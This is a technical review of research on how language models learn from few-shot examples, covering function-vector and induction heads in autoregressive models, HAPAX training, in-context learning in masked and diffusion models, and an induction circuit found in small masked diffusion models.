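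They started with GPT-J, an autoregressive model with 6 billion parameters. For each task, they ran the model on many correct few-shot prompts and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "short", and ran the model again. During this second run they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured the effect on the right answer:

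$$\mathrm{effect}(a)=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a^{\,t})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a^{\,t}$ is head $a$'s average output on task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives the right answer $y$. If the effect is large, the head's output contains information about the task that the shuffled examples lack.

Todd and colleagues averaged the effects over all tasks and kept the ten strongest of GPT-J's 448 heads. The sum of these heads' average outputs on a task is that task's function vector. They tested the vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six tasks such as finding antonyms and naming capitals.

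| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The test includes only questions that the model answers correctly when it has ten good examples, so the figures show how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. Even without examples, this is well over half. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. Adding a vector in late layers has much less effect, which suggests that the vector selects a task that later layers carry out.

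Like induction heads, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples of a few-shot prompt. But some of them don't behave like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens, and their outputs contain information about both the task and possible answers.

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how a model builds the vector from separate examples. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, they blocked attention so that the last token could use only one example and the question, which gave them a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the vector from the full prompt (1 means the same direction) and reproduced most of its effect.

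The heads attend more to some examples than to others. If the task is to capitalise words, "Paris → Paris" is ambiguous because it could also be an example of plain copying, unlike "dog → Dog". When Wang and colleagues made two-thirds of the examples ambiguous in this way, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This preference became stronger when information from earlier examples could reach later ones.

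It is less clear which heads count as function-vector heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads in GPT-J by how far their outputs on a task deviate from a prediction of their average behaviour. On its language task, this method and the one used by Todd and colleagues shared only two of ten heads, yet the best vector from each set scored 0.40. Different groups of heads can apparently supply much the same information, so a list of function-vector heads depends partly on the selection method.

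### Which heads does few-shot learning need?

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two explanations in 12 autoregressive models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, based on the shuffled-prompt test. They took the top 2% of heads on each score.

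Induction heads and function-vector heads had no overlap in seven of the models and only 5–15% overlap in the others. But the scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing induction heads could therefore damage few-shot learning simply because some of them also carry task information.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind by replacing each head's output with its average, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing the top heads on either score did more harm than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads did the most. They then repeated the test but kept any head in the top 2% on the other score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads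 now did about as little harm as removing random heads, but removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

The loss-based measure gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues used this measure, which explains much of the conflict with their findings. Model size explains some of the rest, because the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model.

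The second set of ablations shows that large models can do without heads that specialise in induction. It doesn't show that matching and copying contribute nothing, because heads with high scores on both measures stayed in place. A high score on repeated random text therefore doesn't establish that a model needs a head for anything else. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, another paper from 2025, removes the top 2% of induction-like heads in each layer and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads.

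Induction heads might still be a necessary stage in training. In public training snapshots of the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads, which carry task information, appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, while no head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt therefore conjectured that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They suggested testing this by suppressing induction during training.

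### Training without reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues did so with a method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss leaves out every token that completes a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text. Take this passage:

The bank raised rates on Monday. The bank raised rates again.

The second "bank", "raised" and "rates" don't count towards the loss, because "The bank", "bank raised" and "raised rates" have occurred before. The word "again" counts, since "rates again" is new. Training therefore no longer rewards the model for copying the continuation of a repeated passage.

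An ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters, were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The HAPAX loss excluded 31.7% of these tokens, which roughly indicates how much of ordinary text an induction head could in principle predict. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

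The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks where the model has to produce the answer itself, such as turning a verb into the past tense. Each prompt contained five examples. In some tasks, the right answer can still match an example's answer by chance, so they also ran a version that ruled this out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
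|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens (after 5,000 of 19,900 steps) | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Picking the first of three words in the question | 94.9 | 19.1 |
| 34 tasks, ordinary examples | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| 34 tasks, no example with the same answer | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Four linguistic tasks, ordinary examples | 30.3 | 39.8 |

Losing a third of the training signal doesn't explain the collapse in copying. A control model whose loss excluded the same number of tokens, chosen at random, repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy at the same point in training. The control run ended there, so it doesn't rule out later effects.

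Some of the HAPAX model's advantage when no example shares the answer may come from avoiding the wrong labels in the prompt rather than from learning the task better. Sentiment classification has only two labels, so in this condition every example shows the wrong one. A model that tends to copy labels will then nearly always fail, and the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. The HAPAX model's loss includes the continuation of a repeated token only when that continuation is new, so training discourages repetition. Six of its ten best prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to.

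The linguistic tasks are a cleaner test because the answer almost never appears among the examples. The HAPAX model was clearly better on these tasks, forming 78.2% of past tenses correctly, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model. It also acquired its few-shot abilities at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. Function-vector heads still developed and mattered for these tasks.

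The HAPAX experiments also show that most of the jump Olsson and colleagues reported was better prediction of repeated text. The ordinary model's loss-based score rose suddenly, as usual, while the HAPAX model's score got worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model's jump disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

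This is evidence against the idea that few-shot learning can't develop until many induction heads suddenly form. Induction heads may still play a smaller role, since the HAPAX model kept some prefix matching. A stricter version, which also excluded near-repetitions, left out 52.5% of tokens and cut copying by 89%. Its average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% when no example shared the answer. The cause of this drop is uncertain because the stricter rule also removes useful training signal unrelated to copying. The main results come from one training run per method, although two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Accuracy was low on many tasks, and all three models averaged below 8% on translation.

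### How much of few-shot learning is induction?

Induction matters a great deal when the model has to reproduce something in the prompt. HAPAX training reduced accuracy on nearly all such tasks where it made a significant difference, including picking out the names of people in a sentence. Induction also helps with classification when an example shows the right label, although the sentiment results suggest that the model can be copying the label more than understanding the task. When the answer isn't in the prompt, heads that specialise in exact copying contribute little in models with more than a billion parameters. The direct comparisons stop at 7 billion parameters, so applying this conclusion to today's largest models is an extrapolation.

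Induction would explain more if its definition included copying meaning as well as tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from "concept" induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words. Concept heads are responsible for tasks such as translating single words. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Concept heads do something like the fuzzy induction that Olsson and colleagues had in mind. The standard test for induction heads isn't designed to find them, because it uses random tokens, which have no shared meaning to match.

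Function vectors don't explain all the rest either. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, argue that adding a fixed vector fails on tasks that need several steps of reasoning about the question. They show that the effect of the examples on any attention head has an exact form:

$$u=w\,u'+b$$

Here $u'$ is the head's output when it can't attend to the examples, $w$ is the share of attention that stays on the rest of the prompt, and $b$ is what the head retrieves from the examples. A function vector resembles $b$ alone. Adding a fixed vector can't reproduce the term $w\,u'$, because it changes with each question. Xiong and colleagues also found that the important layers and positions differ between tasks, so a single small set of heads is unlikely to account for all few-shot learning.

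An induction circuit in a masked diffusion model would therefore be good evidence about how that model copies and why repeated text becomes easier to predict, but little evidence about how it learns a new task from examples. To study how it learns new tasks, researchers would need to remove the circuit and test the model on tasks whose answers are absent from the prompt. As a control, they would need to run the same test with an equal number of random heads removed instead.

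## Do non-autoregressive models learn from examples in the prompt?

Non-autoregressive models do learn from examples in their prompts. Researchers first showed this with BERT-era masked language models and have since confirmed it for diffusion models, whose accuracy can rise steeply with more examples. It is harder to say whether non-autoregressive models learn more or less than autoregressive ones, because most comparisons mix what a model learns from the examples with what it could already do, and because the scores depend on choices that autoregressive models don't require.

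### Early evidence from bidirectional models

When GPT-3 drew attention to few-shot learning in 2020, bidirectional models seemed unable to do it. They had learned to fill in single tokens or short gaps, so they couldn't write a full answer after a prompt. *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners* (Patel, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a way around this for mT5, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters. One half of mT5 reads the prompt in both directions, and the other half writes the missing text from left to right.

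The researchers gave mT5 two sentences with their translations and a third with a placeholder for its translation. mT5 often filled the placeholder with only the beginning of the translation, so the researchers kept just the first word, added it to the prompt and ran the model again, repeating this until it produced a stop token. From English to Russian, a single run scored 1.9 out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Repeated runs scored 9.3 when the researchers kept everything the model wrote each time, and 20.1 when they kept only the first word. The weights and examples were the same in all three cases, so a poor few-shot score may reflect how the researchers extracted the answer more than what the model learned.

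Averaged over 182 language pairs, mT5 matched GPT-3 and XGLM, a multilingual autoregressive model, with about half the parameters and a sixteenth of the examples. When Patel and colleagues replaced the human translations in the prompt with mT5's own, mT5 still did better than the other two models did with human translations. Its own translations can't have taught mT5 anything new about the languages, so they probably just cued an ability it already had.

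*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) makes a closer comparison, testing DeBERTa, a BERT-style model with 1.5 billion parameters released a month after GPT-3, against the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Samuel used the same prompts for both models on everything except translation, where GPT-3's prompts didn't work for DeBERTa.

To generate text, Samuel put three mask tokens after the prompt, followed by the end marker that was always present in DeBERTa's training inputs. He kept the prediction for the first mask, added new masks after it and repeated the process. He used two extra masks because the model is likely to finish the sentence at once if the end marker comes right after the mask being predicted. On German-to-English translation, the method scored 23.7 with three masks and 22.4 with two.

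The table gives average scores with no examples and with 4 to 96 examples, depending on the task. The GPT-3 averages for text completion are calculated from the individual task scores and differ slightly from the averages Samuel reported.

| Tasks | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several | DeBERTa, no examples | DeBERTa, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 55.9 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
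| Text completion | 65.9 | 66.8 | 70.2 | 75.4 |
| Translation | 3.2 | 24.9 | 1.3 | 15.0 |
| Question answering and common sense | 34.4 | 40.3 | 31.4 | 36.3 |

DeBERTa leads GPT-3 on language understanding by about the same wide margin with or without examples. Both models gain about 4 points from examples, so the lead reflects prior ability. Examples helped DeBERTa more on text completion and GPT-3 more on translation. Nearly all of DeBERTa's translation gain came from the first example, which raised its average score from 1.3 to 13.8. This also looks more like recognising the task than learning it.

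Samuel attributes the weak translation partly to DeBERTa's small, English-only training text. DeBERTa was also much worse than GPT-3 at recalling facts, scoring 17.9% on TriviaQA's quiz questions against GPT-3's 32.1%. He suggests that a model trained with context on both sides can often find a fact nearby and has less need to store it in its weights, but he didn't test this. The two models also differ in more than their training objective, since DeBERTa's training took over three times as much computation and GPT-3's used far more text. DeBERTa's language-understanding scores fell once prompts had more than about eight examples, probably because it had trained on texts of at most 512 tokens.

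### Training on both objectives

Since the two kinds of model had different strengths, Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, trained single networks on both objectives. An autoregressive model outputs its prediction for a token at the position just before it. Charpentier and Samuel made their networks do the same for masked tokens, so that switching objectives required changing only the input and attention mask.

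They trained models on 100 million words with different mixtures of the autoregressive and masked objectives, then gave each model 20 labelled film reviews and asked whether another review was positive or negative. Always choosing the more common label would score 51.8%. With a causal attention mask, the hybrid models beat this by 0.5 to 5.7 points, while the purely autoregressive and purely masked models fell below it. The best mixture was three parts autoregressive to one part masked. With attention in both directions, the pattern was similar but the scores were lower.

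This hints that the objectives complement each other when training data is scarce. The evidence is weak, though, because the best score is about 57% on a question with two possible answers, and the experiment covers only one task and one number of examples. Charpentier and Samuel also warn that the results may not hold for larger models.

### Diffusion models and the number of examples

LLaDA and iLLaDA's good scores on standard benchmarks don't show that they learn from examples in the prompt. A model that solves a mathematics problem after four worked examples might have solved it just as well without them. Changing the number of examples while keeping the question the same is more informative.

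In *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models*, Xue, Li and Saha (2026) tested three diffusion models (LLaDA-1.5, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B and dQwen3.5-9B) and the autoregressive Qwen3-8B on four tasks. They used prompts with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples, keeping the earlier examples each time they added more. Every model was more accurate on every task with 16 examples than with 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA.

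| Task | 1 example | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Label film reviews with arbitrary letters, one for each sentiment | 14.0 | 76.5 |
| Apply a hidden rule to a list of numbers, such as reversing it | 33.3 | 74.7 |
| Translate into invented words and repeat some of them | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| Pick the director's name out of a question about a film | 64.1 | 94.9 |

The invented words are the clearest case of learning, since no model could know them from training. In one prompt, "pollinate colorful seed" becomes "zkl zkl yil qqn". But all three invented words occur in the examples, so the model could produce much of the answer by looking them up and copying them. It could also copy the director's name. The number lists are better evidence of learning a rule, because the model has to work out from the examples what to do with the numbers.

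The rise on film reviews looks larger than it is. A single example shows only one of the two letters, so nothing in the prompt indicates the letter for the other sentiment. From two examples on, the prompt shows both letters, and choosing between them at random would get about half the answers right. The right baseline for the 76.5% is therefore 50%, not 14%.

This set included no test without examples, but Xue and colleagues ran one on programming. They asked LLaDA-1.5 to update Java code in one or two places, with or without a single example of such an edit. The example raised the success rate by 14.7 percentage points for one place and 17.5 for two. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the edits, and nobody ran the code.

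These experiments are much better evidence that diffusion models learn from examples than that they learn as well as autoregressive ones. The diffusion models received the exact length of each answer in tokens, while Qwen3 had to predict when to stop. In a separate test on number lists, the diffusion models kept only 35–48% of their accuracy when they used predicted lengths instead of exact ones. Nemotron also used causal attention in the comparison with Qwen3, so its results there aren't evidence about bidirectional attention. All three diffusion models filled in their answers one token at a time from left to right, much as an autoregressive model would.

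A diffusion model can also answer several questions in the same text. With 16 examples, LLaDA-1.5 completed 73.6% of number lists correctly when it had one to complete and 72.3% when it had eight. Xue and colleagues then revealed the correct answers one after another and measured how much the original examples still helped with the next. The original examples generally helped less as more answers were revealed, which suggests that finished answers serve as further examples. The number of examples can therefore grow during generation, which makes learning harder to measure.

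### Measuring without a reading order

The loss-based score compares the loss at tokens 50 and 500, but a masked model can use the whole text to predict both. We could impose a reading order by masking everything to the right of the token we want to predict. In a text of 500 tokens, token 50 would then have 49 visible tokens and 450 extra masks, while token 500 would have 499 visible tokens and no extra masks. Any difference in loss could come from the added context or from the smaller number of masks.

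Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) found in *Masks Can Be Distracting* that extra masks can make models worse at learning from examples. They asked models to choose one of three words by a rule, such as "pick the adjective", that only the examples revealed. The prompt mixed ten examples of the rule with 40 irrelevant ones. The answer was one token long, but they added more masks after it and scored only the first prediction. The extra masks lowered LLaDA's accuracy by up to 23 percentage points before instruction tuning and 27 after it. Adding dots instead lowered it by at most 3 points before tuning and 10 after. Dream, which began as an autoregressive model, lost 6 and 8 points with about 20 extra masks.

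The damage is avoidable. LLaDA recovered when it filled in the masks over 40 steps instead of one, and fine-tuning it to ignore extra masks also helped. But an experimenter who reserves far more masks than the answer needs and fills them all at once could easily conclude that LLaDA learns poorly from examples. Piskorz and colleagues therefore recommend that every benchmark report state the number of masks.

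Cutting the text off after the target would remove the masks, but it can make the model predict that the text ends there, a problem Samuel solved with spare masks. Plotting loss against the share of visible tokens doesn't work either, because revealing more tokens also reveals more of the target's immediate neighbours, which make the target easier to guess from ordinary grammar.

Counting examples is better than counting positions, and *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) does this in a theoretical analysis. In its idealised version of autoregressive training, the model predicts each example from those before it, while in masked training it predicts each from all the others. With 16 examples, autoregressive training gives the model an average of 7.5 examples of context per prediction, and masked training always gives it 15. In the analysis,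 this difference doesn't change the main rates at which error falls with more tasks and examples. The result gives no reason to expect masked models to be worse at learning from examples, though it depends on simplifying assumptions and the experiments cover only synthetic functions.

### Ranking answers without a left-to-right likelihood

In many benchmarks, a model chooses between given answers instead of writing one. An autoregressive model can score each answer by the chain rule, predicting each token from those before it.

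BERT-style models didn't train on this kind of prediction, so researchers often use a pseudo-log-likelihood instead. They hide one token of the answer at a time and leave the rest visible. For a prompt $c$ and an answer with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_k$, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(w_i\mid c,\,w_{\neq i})$$

This favours long words that the tokenizer splits into pieces, because each piece is easy to predict from the others. DeBERTa gave "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious", which has nine pieces, a score of −2.1, and gave the much more common word "super" a score of −9.6. Samuel reduced the problem by also hiding the next two tokens.

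He compared several rules for scoring DeBERTa's answers on ReCoRD, a reading test in which the model chooses the name that fits a gap. The prompts contained no examples, and only the scoring rule changed.

| Tokens hidden when scoring each token | Accuracy on ReCoRD |
|---|---|
| That token only | 80.9 |
| That token and the next one | 86.0 |
| That token and the next two (Samuel's choice) | 87.1 |
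| That token and the next three | 86.9 |
| That token and the later pieces of the same word | 78.2 |
| All pieces of the same word | 75.8 |
| None to the left, with the answer scored strictly from left to right | 77.2 |

GPT-3 scored 84.1 on this test, so DeBERTa scores higher than GPT-3 under three of the rules and lower under the other four, even though its weights and the questions stay the same.

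Xue and colleagues score a diffusion model's answer by revealing it one token at a time in a fixed order and multiplying the token probabilities. This is sounder than the pseudo-log-likelihood because the scores of all possible answers of a given length add up to 1, which isn't true of the pseudo-log-likelihood. But a trained model may give the same answer a different probability if the order changes. A proper probability also doesn't guarantee the best ranking, since strict left-to-right scoring was one of the worst rules for DeBERTa.

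### A fair comparison

A fair test would compare two models of the same size and architecture, trained on the same text, that differ only in the order of prediction. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* has already compared such pairs. The task should depend on an arbitrary rule, so that prior knowledge doesn't help, and the answer should be a single token. The choice of scoring rule then wouldn't matter, because every rule reduces to the probability of that token. The diffusion model would also need only one mask, with no length to predict.

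Each question would come with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples, and again with the same examples but their answers shuffled. The gain from $n$ examples is then

$$G_n=\log p(y\mid q,E_n)-\log p(y\mid q,\tilde E_n)$$

where $y$ is the right answer to question $q$, $E_n$ are the real examples and $\tilde E_n$ the shuffled ones. Suppose an autoregressive model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 with real examples and 0.4 with shuffled ones, while a diffusion model gives it 0.6 and 0.15 (invented figures). The autoregressive model is more accurate, but it gains only 0.69 nats from the correct pairing of questions and answers, and the diffusion model gains 1.39. Comparing the shuffled examples with no examples at all would show how much the model gets from the format and the set of possible answers.

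Shuffling is a better control here than hiding the examples' answers. Xue and colleagues masked the answers for diffusion models but removed them from the prompt for autoregressive ones, and they warn that the resulting gains aren't comparable between the two kinds of model. The masks could also hurt the diffusion model's performance, which would make the real examples look more useful than they are.

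The tests should include some tasks whose answers appear in the examples and some whose answers don't, to separate copying from learning a rule. The examples should also be in the same order and at the same distance from the question for both models, because diffusion models use nearby examples best. A further test could put some examples after the question. An autoregressive model can't use these when it fills in the answer, so any gain from them would be in-context learning that depends on reading in both directions.

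## How does a masked diffusion model perform induction?

A masked diffusion model can perform induction by comparing the tokens on either side of a masked position with those on either side of each of the other positions, then copying the token whose neighbours match. Catruna and Radoi identified this circuit in July 2026 in small models they trained for the purpose. Like the autoregressive version, it needs two layers, but it uses both neighbours of the masked position and can copy from later text as well as earlier text. The evidence for the circuit in these small models is strong, but as of December 2026, no published work appears to show it in LLaDA or any other large diffusion language model.

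### Small models and random text

Catruna and Radoi trained masked diffusion models with one, two and three layers, training three models at each depth from different random starting weights. The models are attention-only, without feed-forward layers (MLPs), which makes the flow of information much easier to trace. Every layer has 16 heads, and the residual stream at each position is a vector of 512 numbers. Each model trained on educational web pages for 250,000 steps, with 128 sequences of 512 tokens per step, or about 16.4 billion tokens in total.

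The training procedure was nearly the same as LLaDA's. For each batch, it drew one of 100 noise levels $t$ and masked each token with probability $1-\cos(\pi t/200)$. This masks a little over a third of the tokens on average, compared with half in LLaDA's procedure. The loss was the average over the masked tokens, without LLaDA's weight of $1/t$, and the network didn't take the noise level as input.

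Catruna and Radoi used repeated random tokens, as in the standard test for induction heads. Each sequence had 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 again. They masked 26 tokens in one copy and left the other intact. No two masked tokens were adjacent, so each had real tokens immediately to its left and right. In the forward test, the masked tokens were in the second copy, so the model had to find the answers earlier in the text. In the reverse test, they were in the first copy and the answers came later. Each test used 128 sequences, for a total of 3,328 masked tokens.

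The induction score measures how much the repetition helps:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log p(x_i\mid \text{repeated text})-\log p(x_i\mid \text{control text})\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a hidden token and $N$ is the number of hidden tokens. The control text has masks in the same places but contains no repetition. Subtracting the log probability measured on the control text removes any general bias the model has toward a particular token.

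The two-layer models scored 4.13 nats in the forward test, averaged over the three runs. Since $e^{4.13}\approx 62$, the repetition made the right token about 62 times as probable, on a geometric average. In the reverse test they scored 4.07 nats, a factor of about 59. The three-layer models scored 4.47 nats in the forward test, and the one-layer models stayed close to zero. In the deeper models, induction appeared suddenly after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps and peaked at around 150,000 steps.

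A factor of 62 is far short of perfect copying. The models choose among about 50,000 tokens, so a uniform guess has a loss of 10.8 nats. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses the same figure as a baseline when it tests larger models on repeated random tokens. The control text contains no information about the hidden token, so no model can do better there, on average, than a uniform guess. Perfect copying would therefore score at least 10.8 nats. With a score of 4.13, the average loss on the repeated text is still at least 6.7 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.12% for the right token. That average could combine some confident answers with many failures. The score shows that the model uses the repetition, but not that it usually gets the answer right.

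### From the gap to the answer

Catruna and Radoi write the passage that contains the answer as W X A Y R and the passage with the gap as W X [MASK] Y R:

W X A Y R … W X [MASK] Y R

In words, this could be:

bank raised rates on Monday … bank raised [MASK] on Monday

Here X is "raised", A is "rates" and Y is "on". The position of "rates" in the intact passage is the source. The circuit fills the gap in three steps:

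1. In layer 0, the first layer, two neighbour heads work at the mask. The previous-token head attends to "raised" and the next-token head attends to "on". Each writes information about its token into the residual stream at the mask.
2. The same two heads do the same at every other position. At the source, they also find "raised" on the left and "on" on the right, so they add the same information to the stream there, alongside the information about "rates" itself.
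3. In layer 1, induction heads form a query from the neighbour information at the mask and compare it with keys formed from the neighbour information at the other positions. The source matches, so the heads attend to it. Their values carry the identity of "rates" back to the mask, where it raises the probability of "rates".

The model has to build the query in layer 0 because the mask token is the same everywhere. Suppose a text has two gaps, "raised [MASK] on" and "opened [MASK] for". Before any attention, the residual streams at the two gaps differ only in positional information. A head in layer 0 could use that to look one place to the left or right, but it couldn't search for a word that follows "raised", because the residual stream at the mask has no information about "raised" yet. The two gaps hold different information about their surroundings only after the neighbour heads have acted.

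The circuit combines Q-composition and K-composition because the output of a layer-0 head feeds both the query at the mask and the key at the source. The autoregressive circuit needs mainly K-composition, because the current token is visible and can supply the query.

The shared neighbour heads explain why the forward and reverse scores are so close. A single head uses the same weights to write information about "raised" at both the mask and the source, so the two vectors it writes are nearly identical. The later comparison depends on how similar these vectors are, not on whether the mask or the source comes first.

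The mask's own position also has "raised" on its left and "on" on its right, so its key should match its own query, but attending there would retrieve only the mask token. If this position and the source had equal scores, they would get equal attention, so neither could get more than half. Some of the induction heads put as much as 70% of their attention on the source, so these heads must give the mask's own position a lower score. The mask token's embedding may alter the key in a way that lowers the score, but this is a guess.

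### From score to attention

An induction head has to pick out one position among 512. If the source's attention score, or logit, is higher than those of the 511 other positions by $\Delta$, and the others have equal scores, the softmax gives the source a share of

$$A=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+511}$$

A lead of 5 gives $148/(148+511)$, or about 0.22. A lead of 7 gives $1097/(1097+511)$, or about 0.68.

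| Lead of the source (logits) | Share of attention on the source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.94 |

The source's share of attention stays tiny until its lead reaches 4 or 5 logits, then grows quickly. Adding two logits raises the share by about one percentage point when the lead starts at zero, but by 46 points when it starts at 5. The induction heads Catruna and Radoi identified put between 0.25 and 0.70 of their attention on the source. Under this simplified formula, that would take a lead of about 5.1 to 7.1 logits, a range in which a little extra evidence changes the share substantially.

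### Removing one head at a time

Attention patterns alone don't show that a head matters for the prediction, so Catruna and Radoi ablated the layer-0 heads one at a time. In every model, one previous-token head and one next-token head stood out. In the two-layer models, removing either one lowered the log-probability of the right token by about 2 nats, which divides its probability by about seven. In the representative model whose full results they show, removing any other layer-0 head had a much smaller effect.

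The same pattern appeared in all six models whose internals were examined, though the heads had different indices in each. The scores here are from the forward test.

| Model | Induction score (nats) | Drop without the previous-token head | Drop without the next-token head | Induction heads | Their attention to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, run A | 3.59 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 4 | 0.25–0.42 |
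| Two layers, run B | 3.54 | 2.07 | 1.62 | 4 | 0.25–0.43 |
| Two layers, run C | 3.88 | 2.47 | 1.88 | 4 | 0.34–0.56 |
| Three layers, run A | 4.73 | 3.02 | 3.30 | 5 | 0.44–0.63 |
| Three layers, run B | 4.67 | 3.30 | 2.57 | 4 | 0.56–0.70 |
| Three layers, run C | 4.51 | 3.00 | 2.16 | 4 | 0.53–0.65 |

The induction heads are easy to tell from the other heads in layer 1, none of which puts more than about 0.03 of its attention on the source. Models with a third layer have a weaker group of similar heads there. Some of these read the output of the layer-1 induction heads and others read the neighbour heads directly, but most of the copying still runs from layer 0 to layer 1.

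In every row, the two drops add up to more than the whole score. In the first row, they total 4.21 nats, while the score is only 3.59. Catruna and Radoi explain that both ablations disrupt the same copying step. The drops can overlap in this way because attention passes through a softmax. Suppose an induction head gets 5 logits from the match on the left and 2 from the match on the right (invented figures), so that 0.68 of its attention goes to the source. Removing the right-hand match lowers that share by 0.46, to 0.22, and removing the left-hand match instead lowers it by 0.67, to 0.014. The two losses total 1.13, more than the original share of 0.68. We therefore can't read the drops as the percentage of induction that each neighbour head accounts for.

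### When the two sides disagree

The ablations show that both neighbour heads matter, but not whether the model needs both matches at once before it copies anything. Catruna and Radoi tested this with conflict prompts, in which each side of the gap supports a different answer. For a gap X [MASK] Y, one source passage was X A Q, which matches only on the left, and another was J B Y, which matches only on the right. For example, if the gap is "raised [MASK] on", the sources might be "raised prices after", which supports "prices", and "spoke briefly on", which supports "briefly".

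The six models gave A and B nearly equal probability. The difference in log probability, $\log p(A)-\log p(B)$, was between −0.01 and +0.32, so A was at most about 1.4 times as likely as B. When both source passages supported A, the difference was between 2.1 and 2.8, making A about 8 to 16 times as likely as B. Ablating the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and ablating the next-token head shifted it towards A.

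This is the best evidence for two pathways. Equal probabilities alone would be weak evidence, because a model that copied only when both sides matched should also favour neither answer. But in such a model, removing a neighbour head should not shift the prediction toward the answer on the other side. The prediction does shift predictably in that direction, which shows that each pathway can steer it by itself.

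### How much of the context counts

Weaker heads in layer 0 attend two places to the left or right, so the useful context extends beyond the two neighbours next to the gap. To measure how far it extends, Catruna and Radoi built texts in which only a short stretch around the gap matched the source, and they varied the length of that stretch.

| Matching tokens on each side of the gap | Induction score (nats) | Increase in probability |
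|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | None to speak of |
| 1 | 2.28 | About 10 times |
| 2 | 4.29 | About 73 times |

Longer stretches added almost nothing, so the effective window is five tokens, counting the gap. Models with more heads and layers may use a wider one.

The second token on each side adds 2 nats, but ablating one of the heads that attend to these tokens removes only 0.4 to 0.7. The two tests measure different things, because changing the text removes the outer matches for every head at once, while an ablation disables only one head. Catruna and Radoi attribute the large gain to sharper attention, with the additional matches raising the source's lead at the point where the share of attention grows fastest.

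Large autoregressive models also give longer matches more weight. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention in Mistral 7B and found heads that attend more to an earlier passage when more of the recent text matches it. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) offers a statistical explanation, which is that induction heads copy from exact repeats but also combine evidence from partial matches into a smoothed estimate of the next token. The conflict prompts fit this description, since their two half-matches get about equal weight.

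Because the circuit depends on a small window, masks elsewhere hardly affect it. With the two tokens on each side of the gap visible, the two-layer models' score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71 nats, as masking increased to 90%. When the nearby tokens were masked instead, the score fell to about 0.5 nats. The models also track the overall share of masks, but induction doesn't rely on it. Piskorz and colleagues found that extra masks made LLaDA much worse at learning from examples. The two findings may be compatible, because their models had to infer a rule and apply it to new words, and that ability could suffer while a local copying circuit stays intact.

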